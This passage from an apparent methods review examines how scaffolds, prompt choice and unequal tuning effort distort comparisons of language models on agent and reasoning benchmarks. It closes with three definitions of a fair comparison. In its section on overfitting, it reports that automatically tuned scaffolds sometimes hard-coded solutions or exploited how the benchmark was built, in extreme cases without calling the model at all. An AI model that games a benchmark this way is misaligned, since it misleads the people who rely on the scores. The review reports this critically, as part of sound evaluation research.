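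Qian and colleagues counted how many questions the best scaffold they found for each model fixed and broke. GPT-5.4-mini's scaffold fixed 1,717 of the 3,900 questions and broke 105, or about 88% of the model's failures and 5% of its successes. Gemini's scaffold fixed 772 and broke 63, or about 78% and 2%. Overall, GPT-5.4-mini gained 41 percentage points and Gemini gained 18.

The difference in the two models' baselines accounts for the whole difference in their gains, which otherwise looks like a large difference in how well they use scaffolds. With GPT-5.4-mini's fix and break rates and its own baseline of about 75%, Gemini would still have gained 18 points. These are the best results from many runs, and the two scaffolds came from different builders, so the match may be partly luck.

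The formula also explains why Gemini often did worse with a scaffold on benchmarks where it was already strong. The eight strongest scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini had an average fix rate of 83% and an average break rate of 7%, so the gain would reach zero at a baseline of 92%. Gemini's baseline on MuMA-ToM was 98%. With those rates it would have lost 5 points, and it actually lost 2 on average.

The average hides large differences between builders. The three scaffolds that GPT-5.5 wrote for Gemini scored 100% on BigToM but lowered its MuMA-ToM score to between 88% and 93%. The worst of the three must have made Gemini get at least a tenth of its previously correct MuMA-ToM answers wrong. The scaffolds that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote kept Gemini's MuMA-ToM score between 97% and 99%.

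The same scaffold can raise a weak model's score and lower a strong model's. Suppose a scaffold uses code to answer every question in place of the model, and the code is right 90% of the time. A model that was right half the time gains 40 percentage points, and one that was right 98% of the time loses 8. Qian and colleagues recommend using scaffolds with strong models only on the kinds of question where the model still makes many mistakes.

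Researchers need results for each task to measure *f* and *k*, because many combinations of the two can produce the same gain. They also need a second baseline run to separate the scaffold's effect from chance variation. Suppose a model always solves 40% of the tasks, never solves another 40%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Rerunning it unchanged will, on average, appear to fix 10% of its failures and break 10% of its successes.

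### Is there a headroom law?

Qian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between gain and headroom and call the relationship a law. Both quantities are calculated from the baseline, and this overlap alone could produce most of the correlation.

If the baseline and final scores were unrelated and had the same variance *v*, the gain would have variance 2*v*, headroom would have variance *v*, and their covariance would be *v*. The correlation between gain and headroom would then be *v*/√(2*v* × *v*), or about 0.71, which is close to the reported 0.75.

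Unrelated baselines and final scores produce an even higher correlation between gain and headroom when the baselines vary more than the final scores, as they do here. Averaged over builders, the two models' baselines on the four benchmarks range from 41% to 98%, and their final scores from 70% to 96%. Unrelated scores with these spreads would have a correlation of 0.89, and the real averages have one of 0.87.

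The pattern isn't just the result of unlucky baseline runs, though, because each benchmark has at least 600 questions. But a correlation of this size fits more than one explanation. Qian and colleagues take it as a sign that scaffolds recover ability the model already has but doesn't reliably use. If code solved most of each problem and the model's ability hardly mattered, final scores would also have little to do with baselines, and the correlation would be just as high.

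Another option is to correlate the gain with the average of the baseline and final scores, which removes the built-in correlation when the two scores have equal variance. For the eight pairs of averages, this correlation is −0.65, so gains tend to be larger where scores are lower. However, eight points are too few to rely on, and a ceiling that reduces the spread of the final scores would produce the same result.

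A better approach is to estimate headroom from different runs. Shah (2026) did this in *SimGuide*, a study of how best to tell an agent about its user. The benchmark has 47 planning tasks, such as booking travel, for nine invented users. Each user has separate preferences for different parts of life, such as work and family, and these can conflict. A judge model scored how well each plan respected them, from 0 to 1.

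Shah tested adding a worked example for each preference, describing a past decision in which the user had applied it. These examples helped more on tasks where the model had more room to improve. The correlation between this headroom and the gain was 0.48 when Shah measured headroom with the same baseline scores used to calculate the gain, but 0.24 when it was measured from two other versions of the prompt. Shah attributes roughly half of the larger figure to regression to the mean, because a task that scores low by bad luck will probably score higher the next time.

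The correlation of 0.24 is still about three standard errors from zero. The examples added 0.061 on the half of the tasks with more headroom and 0.022 on the other half. Headroom matters here, but it explains only a small part of the variation.

### Where is the ceiling?

Headroom is 100% minus the baseline only if a perfect score is possible. A benchmark with wrong answer keys or impossible tasks has a lower ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the best score that any model has reached as the ceiling, instead of assuming 100%. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if its top five models are too close to tell apart and near that best score. If the top models bunch together at a low level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model might end.

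By their measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks are saturated. That proportion is rather sensitive to their choice of settings. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, which makes scores look harder to tell apart. When they tried other settings, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed, but about four in five benchmarks moved to a different category.

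GAIA's Level 1 may have a ceiling well below 100%. Excluding server failures, six of the nine combinations of frontier model and scaffold that Starace tested scored between 83% and 85%. GPT-5.5 went from 81.1% with ReAct to 84.9% with the planner-then-executor scaffold. If every question is answerable, that scaffold removed a fifth of GPT-5.5's failures. If the true ceiling is 85%, it removed nearly all the failures that any scaffold could have. Scaffolds also helped Claude Opus 4.7 much more at Level 2 than at Level 1, where it already scored 83% with ReAct, and Starace gives a ceiling as one of two possible explanations.

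### Strong models that stop gaining

Shah's results show how a benchmark becomes less useful for comparing scaffolds as models improve. The table gives each model's score when the prompt set out the user's preferences in a structured form, before Shah added the worked examples.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with structured preferences | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |
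| Gain from worked examples | +0.094 | +0.029 | +0.002 |
| Tasks already at full marks | 2 of 47 | 8 of 47 | 35 of 47 |
| Comparisons with a detectable difference | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

For each comparison between two ways of presenting the user's preferences, Shah calculated the smallest difference the benchmark could reliably detect. All five differences exceeded these thresholds for Llama, but only two did for Claude.

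It's unclear from these results whether worked examples help only the weaker models or whether the stronger ones had less left to gain. The examples removed about 32% of Llama's shortfall from a perfect score. Removing the same share of GPT-4o's shortfall would have produced a gain of 0.056, which is inside the confidence interval for GPT-4o's gain (−0.004 to 0.063). For Claude, the gain would have been 0.015, just under the 0.017 that the benchmark could detect.

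In another comparison from the same study, scores had more room to rise. Without any information about the user, the three models scored between 0.35 and 0.54. Adding the structured preferences raised Llama's score by 0.357, GPT-4o's by 0.367 and Claude's by 0.418, so the strongest model gained the most.

Claude's ceiling may also come partly from the grader. GPT-4o, the judge, gave higher marks than a second judge, and their marks differed by 0.3 on average. If a lenient judge gives full marks to a plan with faults, a scaffold that corrects those faults can't raise the score.

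Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reported that a prompt that helps one model can harm a stronger one, and called this the "prompting inversion". Khan gave older OpenAI models grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark with three kinds of prompt: the bare question, the question with an instruction to think step by step, and a longer prompt with strict rules, such as using only the numbers in the problem and no common sense.

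| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.4% |
| Strict rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.0% |

The strict rules beat the step-by-step prompt on the two weaker models and lost to it on GPT-5, which is a crossover if the results hold. The loss on GPT-5 is probably real, because it is 31 extra errors on 1,317 problems, nearly three standard errors. The gain on GPT-4o is only four problems in 100, or about 1.3 standard errors. Khan ran each problem once per prompt and ran the full benchmark only on GPT-5, so the gains on the weaker models are uncertain.

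Even if the gain on GPT-4o and the loss on GPT-5 are both real, they don't show that stronger models respond worse to rules. In Khan's breakdown of errors by type, the rules introduced at most two new errors among the 93 problems that GPT-4o had solved with the step-by-step prompt, and three among the 99 that GPT-5 had solved. These break rates are too close to tell apart. The models differed more in how many errors were left to fix, with seven for GPT-4o and one for GPT-5. The fix-and-break formula therefore predicts that the same prompt will help GPT-4o and hurt GPT-5.

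Khan argues that the rules act as guardrails for mid-level models and handcuffs for advanced ones, and some of the individual mistakes fit this explanation. When told to avoid common sense, GPT-5 refused to assume that cups of lemonade sold "at the same price" as the day before cost the same per cup. Other mistakes involve questions with debatable wording. One problem describes a phone as "two times older" than a one-year-old phone; the answer key is two years, but GPT-5 interpreted the phrase as three. When a model solves nearly everything else, a few questions like this can decide which prompt looks better.

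### Floors and ceilings in GAIA's file tasks

Starace predicted that the planner-then-executor scaffold would do best on tasks with an attached document, such as a spreadsheet or PDF. GAIA has six of these tasks at Level 1 and ten at Level 2. For each of the ten combinations of model and level, Starace took the scaffold's gain over ReAct on document tasks and subtracted its gain on all the other tasks. The difference was clearly positive for one combination, but that effect disappeared when Starace left out the server failures. It was clearly negative for four: Haiku at both levels, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 at Level 2.

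With ReAct, Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered every Level 2 document question correctly on all three attempts, so no scaffold could have improved their scores on those questions. Gemini's result, its change on documents minus its change on everything else, was −22.6 points. The published totals imply that with the scaffold it failed one of its 30 attempts on document tasks and gained 19 points on everything else. The large gain on other tasks therefore counted as evidence against the scaffold on documents.

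Haiku's low scores on the document tasks with planner-then-executor, 17% at Level 1 and 30% at Level 2, reflect a real loss from the scaffold, though Starace treats them as a floor effect. The published totals imply that Haiku got 13 of 18 attempts right at Level 1 and 20 of 30 at Level 2 with ReAct. With planner-actor-rater, it got 13 of 18 and 16 of 30. The loss is much better evidence against Starace's prediction than the results for Gemini and GPT-5.5. One possible cause is that the planner works without tools and so may write its plan before the executor has opened the document.

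### Does the choice of scaffold matter less for newer models?

Guo and colleagues compiled public results on SWE-bench Verified that seem to show scaffolds mattering less as models improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a range of 20 points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a range of 4.4 points.

A ceiling compresses gains measured in points, so the range of scores across models should narrow somewhat. But the range also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.83 to 0.24. It would have stayed the same if scaffolds had added the same log-odds to every model, so this kind of ceiling effect can't explain the narrowing by itself.

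The comparison has several other problems. The 33.6% entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated June 2024, while the table's notes list an October 2024 version of the model for other entries. Without the June entry, this model's range is only 4.6 points, or 0.18 in log-odds, and the narrowing disappears. The newer range combines two models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and covers three scaffolds, compared with six for the older model. If the scaffolds' effects vary equally in both groups, the expected range for six is about 1.5 times that for three.

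Following the same two scaffolds across several models gives a cleaner comparison. The compilation allows this for mini-SWE-agent (the 100-line scaffold) and SWE-agent with a set of shell and editing tools.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Point gain | Log-odds gain | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 0.43 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 0.35 | 21% |
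| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 0.27 | 17% |

Stronger models gained less from the larger scaffold, in both points and log-odds, but the share of failures it removed fell much less. A scaffold that fixed about a fifth of every model's failures and caused almost no new ones would produce roughly this pattern, so the shrinking gains don't show that newer models make less use of the tools. Each gain has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the decline from 10.4 to 5.6 points could be partly chance. The entries may also differ in reasoning settings and retry budgets.

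On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the choice of scaffold does not appear to matter less for stronger models. GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6% across scaffolds, a range of 15.7 points. The ranges for three newer models were 13.7 points (GPT-5.3-Codex), 18.4 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 20.8 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). In log-odds, the range was 0.65 for GPT-5 and between 0.68 and 1.02 for the newer models. The highest score was about 80%, so the newer models still had room to differ. These are also leaderboard entries, and the number of scaffolds differs by model.

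### Choosing tasks that can show a gain

The most direct remedy is to compare the models on tasks that are moderately difficult for both. A researcher can run each model several times with the plain scaffold and keep the tasks that both models solve, for example, between 20% and 80% of the time. A real improvement in either model can then show up in its score.

The runs that select the tasks must be separate from the runs that measure the gain. Suppose a model solves every task half the time, and a researcher keeps only the tasks it failed in its baseline run. Its baseline on those tasks is 0%, but it would score about 50% if run again with no scaffold, so the measured gain is inflated. The same problem arises when a "hard subset" is built from one model's failures and that model is then tested on it. If the other model had no part in the selection, its gain is not inflated in this way, and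 the comparison will be wrong.

Two very unequal models may have no suitable tasks in common. If the strong model's log-odds are four units higher on every task, even the best tasks are ones the weak model solves 12% of the time and the strong one 88%. A researcher can then add a third model of intermediate strength and compare it with each of the others on tasks that suit that pair. Starace makes a similar suggestion for GAIA's file tasks, which need a larger pool and models that are neither at the floor nor at the ceiling.

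Adding more tasks of the same kind helps less than adding harder ones. Shah estimates that detecting a gain as small as the one GPT-4o got from worked examples would take about 130 tasks, but argues that the benchmark needs harder tasks to stay useful for the strongest models.

Readers need the distribution of task scores, not just the average, to judge whether a benchmark could have shown a gain. If a model solves every task half the time, its average is 50%, and one extra unit of log-odds on each task raises its score by 23 points. If it solves half of the tasks 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, its average is also 50%, but the same improvement adds only 2 points. METR's suite is closer to this second pattern than its averages suggest, since repeated attempts at a task usually had the same result. A count of the tasks at zero, at full marks and in between fits on one line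 of a table. Shah's counts of 2, 8 and 35 tasks at full marks explain most of the change in the benchmark's power.

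## How much of a difference can unequal tuning produce?

Even on tasks of suitable difficulty, one model can look better than another because people have tuned its scaffold more. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that compares an agent's successful and failed attempts at the same task and turns the differences into rules for the scaffold. With this method, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The paper reports that this is 5.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, the best of the ten other models it lists. But Astra's score came from public results with Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold that nobody had tuned for Astra in the same way.

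| Scaffold for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek's score | Lead over GPT-6 Astra with Terminus 2 (89.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 84.3% | −5.6 points |
| DeepSeek's own scaffold | 89.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek's own scaffold, tuned | 95.5% | +5.6 points |

Neither model changed between the rows. DeepSeek gained half of the 11-point swing from its maker's scaffold and half from tuning, which used 300 earlier attempts at other tasks. The before-and-after comparison is still good evidence that the method improves an agent. It is much weaker evidence about which model is better, since Astra might also have gained from its maker's scaffold and from tuning.

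### How one model ends up with more

One model can get a larger budget than another. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from extra attempts alone. With a scaffold that had only a command line, three models averaged 68.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When each model made five attempts at every task and selected the one it judged best, the average rose to 72.3%. In a separate set of runs, the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to pick out a successful attempt, and the average rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. A user wouldn't normally have those tests, so the second gain is an upper limit on the gain from five attempts. It is still larger than most published scaffold gains.

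Giving every model the same limits doesn't guarantee equal spending. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that the extra cost of one scaffold over another ranged from under 10% with some models to three or four times with others.

Developers also fix bugs only where they look for them. In the same study, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent. The likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't let the model continue after it reaches the length limit on a single response. This ended 34 attempts with OpenCode, 33 of which failed, compared with one attempt with Claude Code and none with mini-SWE-agent. On a harder set of tasks, 11 of Qwen's 45 attempts with mini-SWE-agent overflowed the context window because mini-SWE-agent never trims the conversation.

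Anyone who read Qwen's logs could find these faults, but a developer who tested OpenCode only with models that write shorter responses would never see the first one. Researchers are also more likely to look for a bug when a score surprises them. If they expect a strong model to do well, they will investigate its bad results but accept a weak model's bad results as normal, which makes the strong model appear to gain more from the scaffold.

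Finally, a company can train a model inside the scaffold it plans to sell with the model, which can tie the two closely together. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains a model and its scaffold together on simulated household chores. The model's success rate without the scaffold fell from 82.5% to 48.0% between two saved versions. The newer model could also fail with an older scaffold. On one chore, it succeeded in 14 turns without a scaffold but hit the 50-turn limit with the old one, which had failed to register that an object was already clean.

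The evidence that commercial models do best in their makers' scaffolds is mixed. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The model scored 71.9% with OpenAI's Codex, 69.7% with a bare command line, 62.9% with Terminus 2 and 47.2% with OpenCode. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compiled public results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark, and Anthropic's own Claude Code came last of nine scaffolds, at 58.0%. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well models improve other agents' scaffolds. In 20 pairings of model and task, the models did better while working in a shared scaffold 11 times and in their makers' own 9 times. On GAIA, both GPT models did much better in Codex, while the Claude models and Kimi showed little difference. A researcher therefore can't correct for the advantage of a maker's own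 scaffold by subtracting a standard amount.

### The best of many tries

Suppose a team tries 20 configurations of a scaffold, with different prompts, tools and settings, and reports the best one. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of 20 will beat a single try by about 7.5 points on average, because the largest of 20 random draws lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean (1.87 × 4 ≈ 7.5).

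| Configurations tried | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected advantage over a single try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 points |

If a team tries 20 configurations on one model and one on another, the first model will appear to gain 7.5 points more from scaffolding, even if both models respond identically to every configuration. The first few tries matter most, so the difference between 20 tries and 5 is only 2.8 points.

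Lee and colleagues built Meta-Harness, a system in which a coding agent writes new scaffolds after studying the code, scores and logs of earlier ones. As a control, they also had scaffolds written independently, without learning from earlier ones. On a text classification task, the median control scaffold scored 34.0% and the best scored 44.2%, so picking the best one gained about 10 points over the median.

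Models can also gain different amounts from the same number of tries. If a model's scores across configurations have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 configurations should score about 3.7 points above its average. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the gain is about 15 points. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues found that the weakest model's scores varied far more across seven scaffolds than the strongest model's did, so the same search would probably help the weakest model more. That extra gain is real if it holds on new tasks.

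### How much of the gain lasts?

The configuration that scores best in tuning is usually both good and lucky. To separate the two, researchers tune on one group of tasks, the development set, and measure the final score on another, the test set, where the luck from tuning does not carry over.

The share of the winner's lead that should last is the variance of the real differences between configurations divided by the variance of their observed scores. The next table applies this to the 20-configuration example, where the observed scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. It assumes a success rate near 50% and a correlation of 0.6 between two configurations' results on the same tasks, which is roughly what Kimi K3's results on Terminal-Bench 4 implied.

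| Tasks in the development set | Standard deviation due to luck | Winner's lead that lasts | Winner's lead that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.4 points | 6.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 250 | 2.0 points | 5.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 89 | 3.4 points | 2.2 points | 5.2 points |
| 62 | 4.0 points | 0 | 7.5 points |

With 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, most of the measured gain from tuning is real, but with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, less than a third of it is. With about 62 tasks, luck alone would make equally good configurations differ by 4 points, so a team could spend weeks tuning without any real improvement.

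Wang and colleagues tested whether gains from automatic tuning carry over to new tasks. They split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing the final scaffold and 34 for testing. On the test tasks, the tuned scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.6's score by +1.2 points, GPT-5.4's by 0.0 and GPT-5.4 mini's by −1.4, an average of about zero. When they had tuned and tested on the same 89 tasks, the average gain was 2.1 points. With only 34 test tasks, each change has a standard error of perhaps 6 points, so the results rule out large gains on new tasks but not modest ones.

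*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gains from automatic tuning into overfitting, extra model calls and improvement that carries over to other tasks. It attributes an average of 89% of the gain to overfitting. Some scaffolds contained ready-made solutions or recipes that exploited how the benchmark's questions were built. In the most extreme cases, the scaffold no longer called the model.

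Testing on new tasks from the same benchmark can miss overfitting. *Bad Genius* (2026) points out that a scaffold can learn a shortcut that also works on the test set, because every task in the benchmark follows the same format and procedure. A different benchmark is a stricter test. When Xia and colleagues tuned a scaffold with Meta-Harness, it did better on the development tasks but lost 4.1 points on DeepSWE, a separate set of 113 programming tasks. The tuned scaffold fixed enough failures to add 12.7 points but broke enough successes to remove 16.8. On DeepSWE, two other tuning methods gained 0.3 points each, and Xia and colleagues' own method gained 3.2.

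The theory-of-mind study by Qian and colleagues is more encouraging. The scaffolds' best scores on the 195 questions used for tuning were on average only 2.1 points higher than their scores on the full set, and the two scores correlated at 0.96 across runs. But both sets of questions came from the same four benchmarks, so the scaffolds could still have been tuned to features that other theory-of-mind questions lack.

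Measuring gains on a separate test set removes the part that came from luck during tuning, but it doesn't make the tuning equal. If a tuned model keeps a 5-point gain on new tasks, that gain is real, but an untuned model might also have gained 5 points if it had been tuned.

### What prompts alone can do

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) studied how prompts affect results on HELM, a framework that ranks models using the same prompt for all of them. They tested six older models on seven benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and medicine. Besides HELM's standard prompt, they tried the same instruction in a more structured format, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and two automatic optimisers. Both optimisers chose worked examples, and one also rewrote the instructions. Every model got 16 trials with one optimiser and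 13 with the other, and neither optimiser saw the test questions.

| Model | Standard prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Best prompting method | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 2.3 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 5.0 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 4.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 7.0 points |
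| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% | 12.6 points |

The average gain was about 6 points, and the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Nearly all of the gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning. The optimisers added almost nothing on average and sometimes lowered scores. On one benchmark with only 35 questions for choosing between prompts, an optimiser lowered Llama's score from 64.7% to 56.5%, while the simple step-by-step prompt raised it to 68.5%.

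Some of the ranking changes could be due to chance. On that same benchmark, o3-mini led Claude by 0.8 points with the standard prompt and trailed it by 2.2 with the best prompts, but both differences are within the margin of error. The change is much clearer on grade-school maths, where GPT-4o trailed Gemini by 2.9 points with the standard prompt and led it by 6.5 with the best prompts.

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) examines how rankings of embedding models change when developers choose their own prompts, as a public leaderboard for these models allows. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare it. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six small models on 11 datasets, with about 40 reasonable prompts for each. A model could rise from fifth to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. When the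 others used their worst prompts instead, any of the six could come first, including the one that ranked last by default.

The first scenario requires only that a developer report the prompt that worked best, even without intending to mislead. The second requires one party to control every prompt, as a company does when it publishes a table comparing its model with its rivals. In both cases, the researchers chose the best prompts using the same scores they reported, so part of the effect is luck.

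The gap can be much larger for agents. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the same simple scaffold, with two command shells, a file editor and limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use that model. They say the best scaffolds usually give models more tools or more computation, and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests. The 29-point gap therefore combines several kinds of extra effort and the advantage of picking the best of many public entries.

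The choice of scaffold also greatly affected their forecasts. They expected models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 based on the best public results, but in January 2028 based on the simple scaffold. The two forecasts for January 2026 were 33 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 points apart on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. They suggest the difference was smaller on Cybench because other teams had put far less work into that benchmark. If so, the size of a measured elicitation gap depends partly on how popular the benchmark is.

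### What counts as a unit of effort?

Researchers who want to give two models equal tuning effort can count the configurations tried for each, but this count can be a poor measure of effort. In Qian and colleagues' study, the number of times a builder tested its scaffold on the example questions was only weakly correlated with the final score (r = 0.17). Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.7 rounds of testing and its scaffolds scored 0.713, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 4.0 rounds and its scaffolds scored 0.813.

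Testing may still help. Within a run, scores on the example questions rose by an average of 21.6 points from the first version to the best one. Most runs had about five rounds because the instructions encouraged builders to test sparingly, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely.

The builder's reasoning effort mattered much more. Qian and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini at four reasoning-effort settings, with six runs at each. The average score rose from 0.711 at low effort to 0.793 at medium, 0.807 at high and 0.856 at the highest setting. That 14.5-point range is about the size of the gap between GPT-5.4-mini's average gain and Gemini-3.5-flash's in the same study. Using low effort for one model and the highest for the other could have hidden that gap or nearly doubled it.

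Token counts capture some of this, because a model that reasons more uses more tokens. But a strong builder makes more progress per token than a weak one. Staff hours have the same problem, since an engineer who has spent a year working with Claude will get more out of an hour with Claude than an hour with Qwen.

The gain from tuning also depends on the amount of development data. Xia and colleagues varied the number of tasks that their method learned from, with three attempts at each. With 25 tasks the tuned scaffold lost 3.2 points on the new benchmark, and with 50 it lost 2.4. With 75 it gained 1.2, and with 100 it gained 3.2. Researchers who gave one model 50 tasks and another 100 might conclude that tuning hurts the first model and helps the second.

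No single unit of tuning effort works for every comparison, so it is more informative to publish a curve showing how each model's score on new tasks changes as its tuning effort doubles. If both curves have flattened, a twofold difference in effort matters little. If one is still rising steeply, that model's measured gain is a lower limit, and more tuning could change the comparison.

### Moving a tuned scaffold to another model

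Researchers often develop a scaffold on one model and then run other models with it unchanged, which could give the first model the largest gain. Neither of two studies of automatic tuning shows a consistent advantage for the model used for tuning.

Lin and colleagues started with GPT-5.4 and a single command-line tool. Over ten rounds, their system studied the model's logs, edited the scaffold and dropped edits that didn't help. They then tested the final scaffold with other models on the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues used Meta-Harness to develop a way of looking up solved problems that might help with a new olympiad-level maths problem. They chose the best of 109 versions using GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, and tested that version with five models on 200 new problems.

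| Study | Model | Before | After | Point gain | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.4, high reasoning (tuned on) | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 | 0.38 |
| | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 | 0.26 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 | 0.41 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B (tuned on) | 47.6% | 50.6% | 3.0 | 0.12 |
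| | Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | about 46.5% | about 3.9 | 0.16 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 28.8% | 30.4% | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 34.9% | 6.3 | 0.29 |
| | GPT-5.4 nano | 23.0% | 31.7% | 8.7 | 0.44 |

Lin and colleagues suggest that models further from the benchmark's ceiling gained more because they rely more on the coordination the scaffold provides. The table supports this only loosely. DeepSeek gained the most, but Gemini, the weakest of the four, gained the least. With 89 tasks, each gain has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so the order could easily be due to chance. In Lee and colleagues' study, the weakest model gained the most, but GPT-5.4 mini, which started only slightly higher, gained the least.

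The maths results are reasonable evidence that the scaffold contains generally useful engineering, because the test problems were new. Lin and colleagues provide weaker evidence, because they ran the other models on the same tasks that they had used for tuning. A scaffold fitted to those tasks can help any model with them. When they moved the scaffold to SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, although the model used 12% fewer tokens.

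The tuning had also fitted the step and time limits to GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting. The gain was 7.3 points at that setting but only 2.3 at the medium and extra-high settings. Lin and colleagues suggest that more attempts ran out of time at extra-high. Tuning a scaffold's limits for one reasoning setting can therefore make its gain much larger there than at other settings of the same model.

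Some scaffolds hardly help a model they weren't tuned on. *AutoSaddler* (2026) compares several tuning methods, using Claude Opus 4.6 both to write the scaffolds and to run them, and then tests the scaffolds on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On GAIA2, another test of general assistants, Haiku scored 30.0% with the default scaffold, 30.2% with the one from Meta-Harness, and 35.6% with the one from AutoSaddler's own method. Whether a weak model benefits from a strong model's scaffold seems to depend heavily on the tuning method.

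### Three meanings of a fair comparison

A "fair" comparison of models can mean that every model used the same scaffold, got an equal tuning budget, or used the best scaffold known for it. These three kinds of comparison can rank models differently.

Using the **same scaffold for all models** measures how they perform when only the model changes. It suits a company choosing a model for a scaffold it already has. The objection is that a shared scaffold isn't neutral, because its developers tested it on particular models and its limits, prompts and tools reflect what those models needed. *HarnessOpt-Bench* shows that this can affect which models appear to gain more. On GAIA, results from the shared scaffolds alone suggested that stronger models were more sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers added each model maker's own scaffold.

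Giving each model an equal tuning budget measures how far a fixed amount of work takes it, which is what a team choosing a model to build on needs to know. Wang and colleagues did something like this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which agents must work out the rules. Each model had 2,000 actions, and one version of the scaffold let the model write its own notes and tools as it played. Compared with simply refining its play, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Claude gained twice as many points, but both scores rose by about 80%, so even with equal budgets the comparison depended on whether gains were measured in points or percentages.

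The main objection to equal budgets is that the same budget may not tune each model equally well. Engineers may know one model better, and earlier public work on a popular model gives it a head start that isn't counted in the budget. A fixed budget may also be enough for one model to reach its plateau but too little for another.

Comparing models using the **best known scaffold for each** measures what people can get from each model today, so it suits forecasters and anyone assessing risks. However, popular models get more attention, which can distort the comparison. Suppose two models respond identically to scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 4 points across configurations, but the public has built 50 scaffolds for one and 5 for the other. The best scaffold for the first would beat that model's average by 9.0 points, and the best for the second by 4.7. The comparison would show a difference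 of more than 4 points that comes entirely from popularity. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback, that the scaffold almost always differs from one data point to the next.

Choosing a scaffold for each model may matter less than these examples suggest when researchers choose among finished products and score their choices on new tasks, as in *Harness-Bench*, where the benefit was small.

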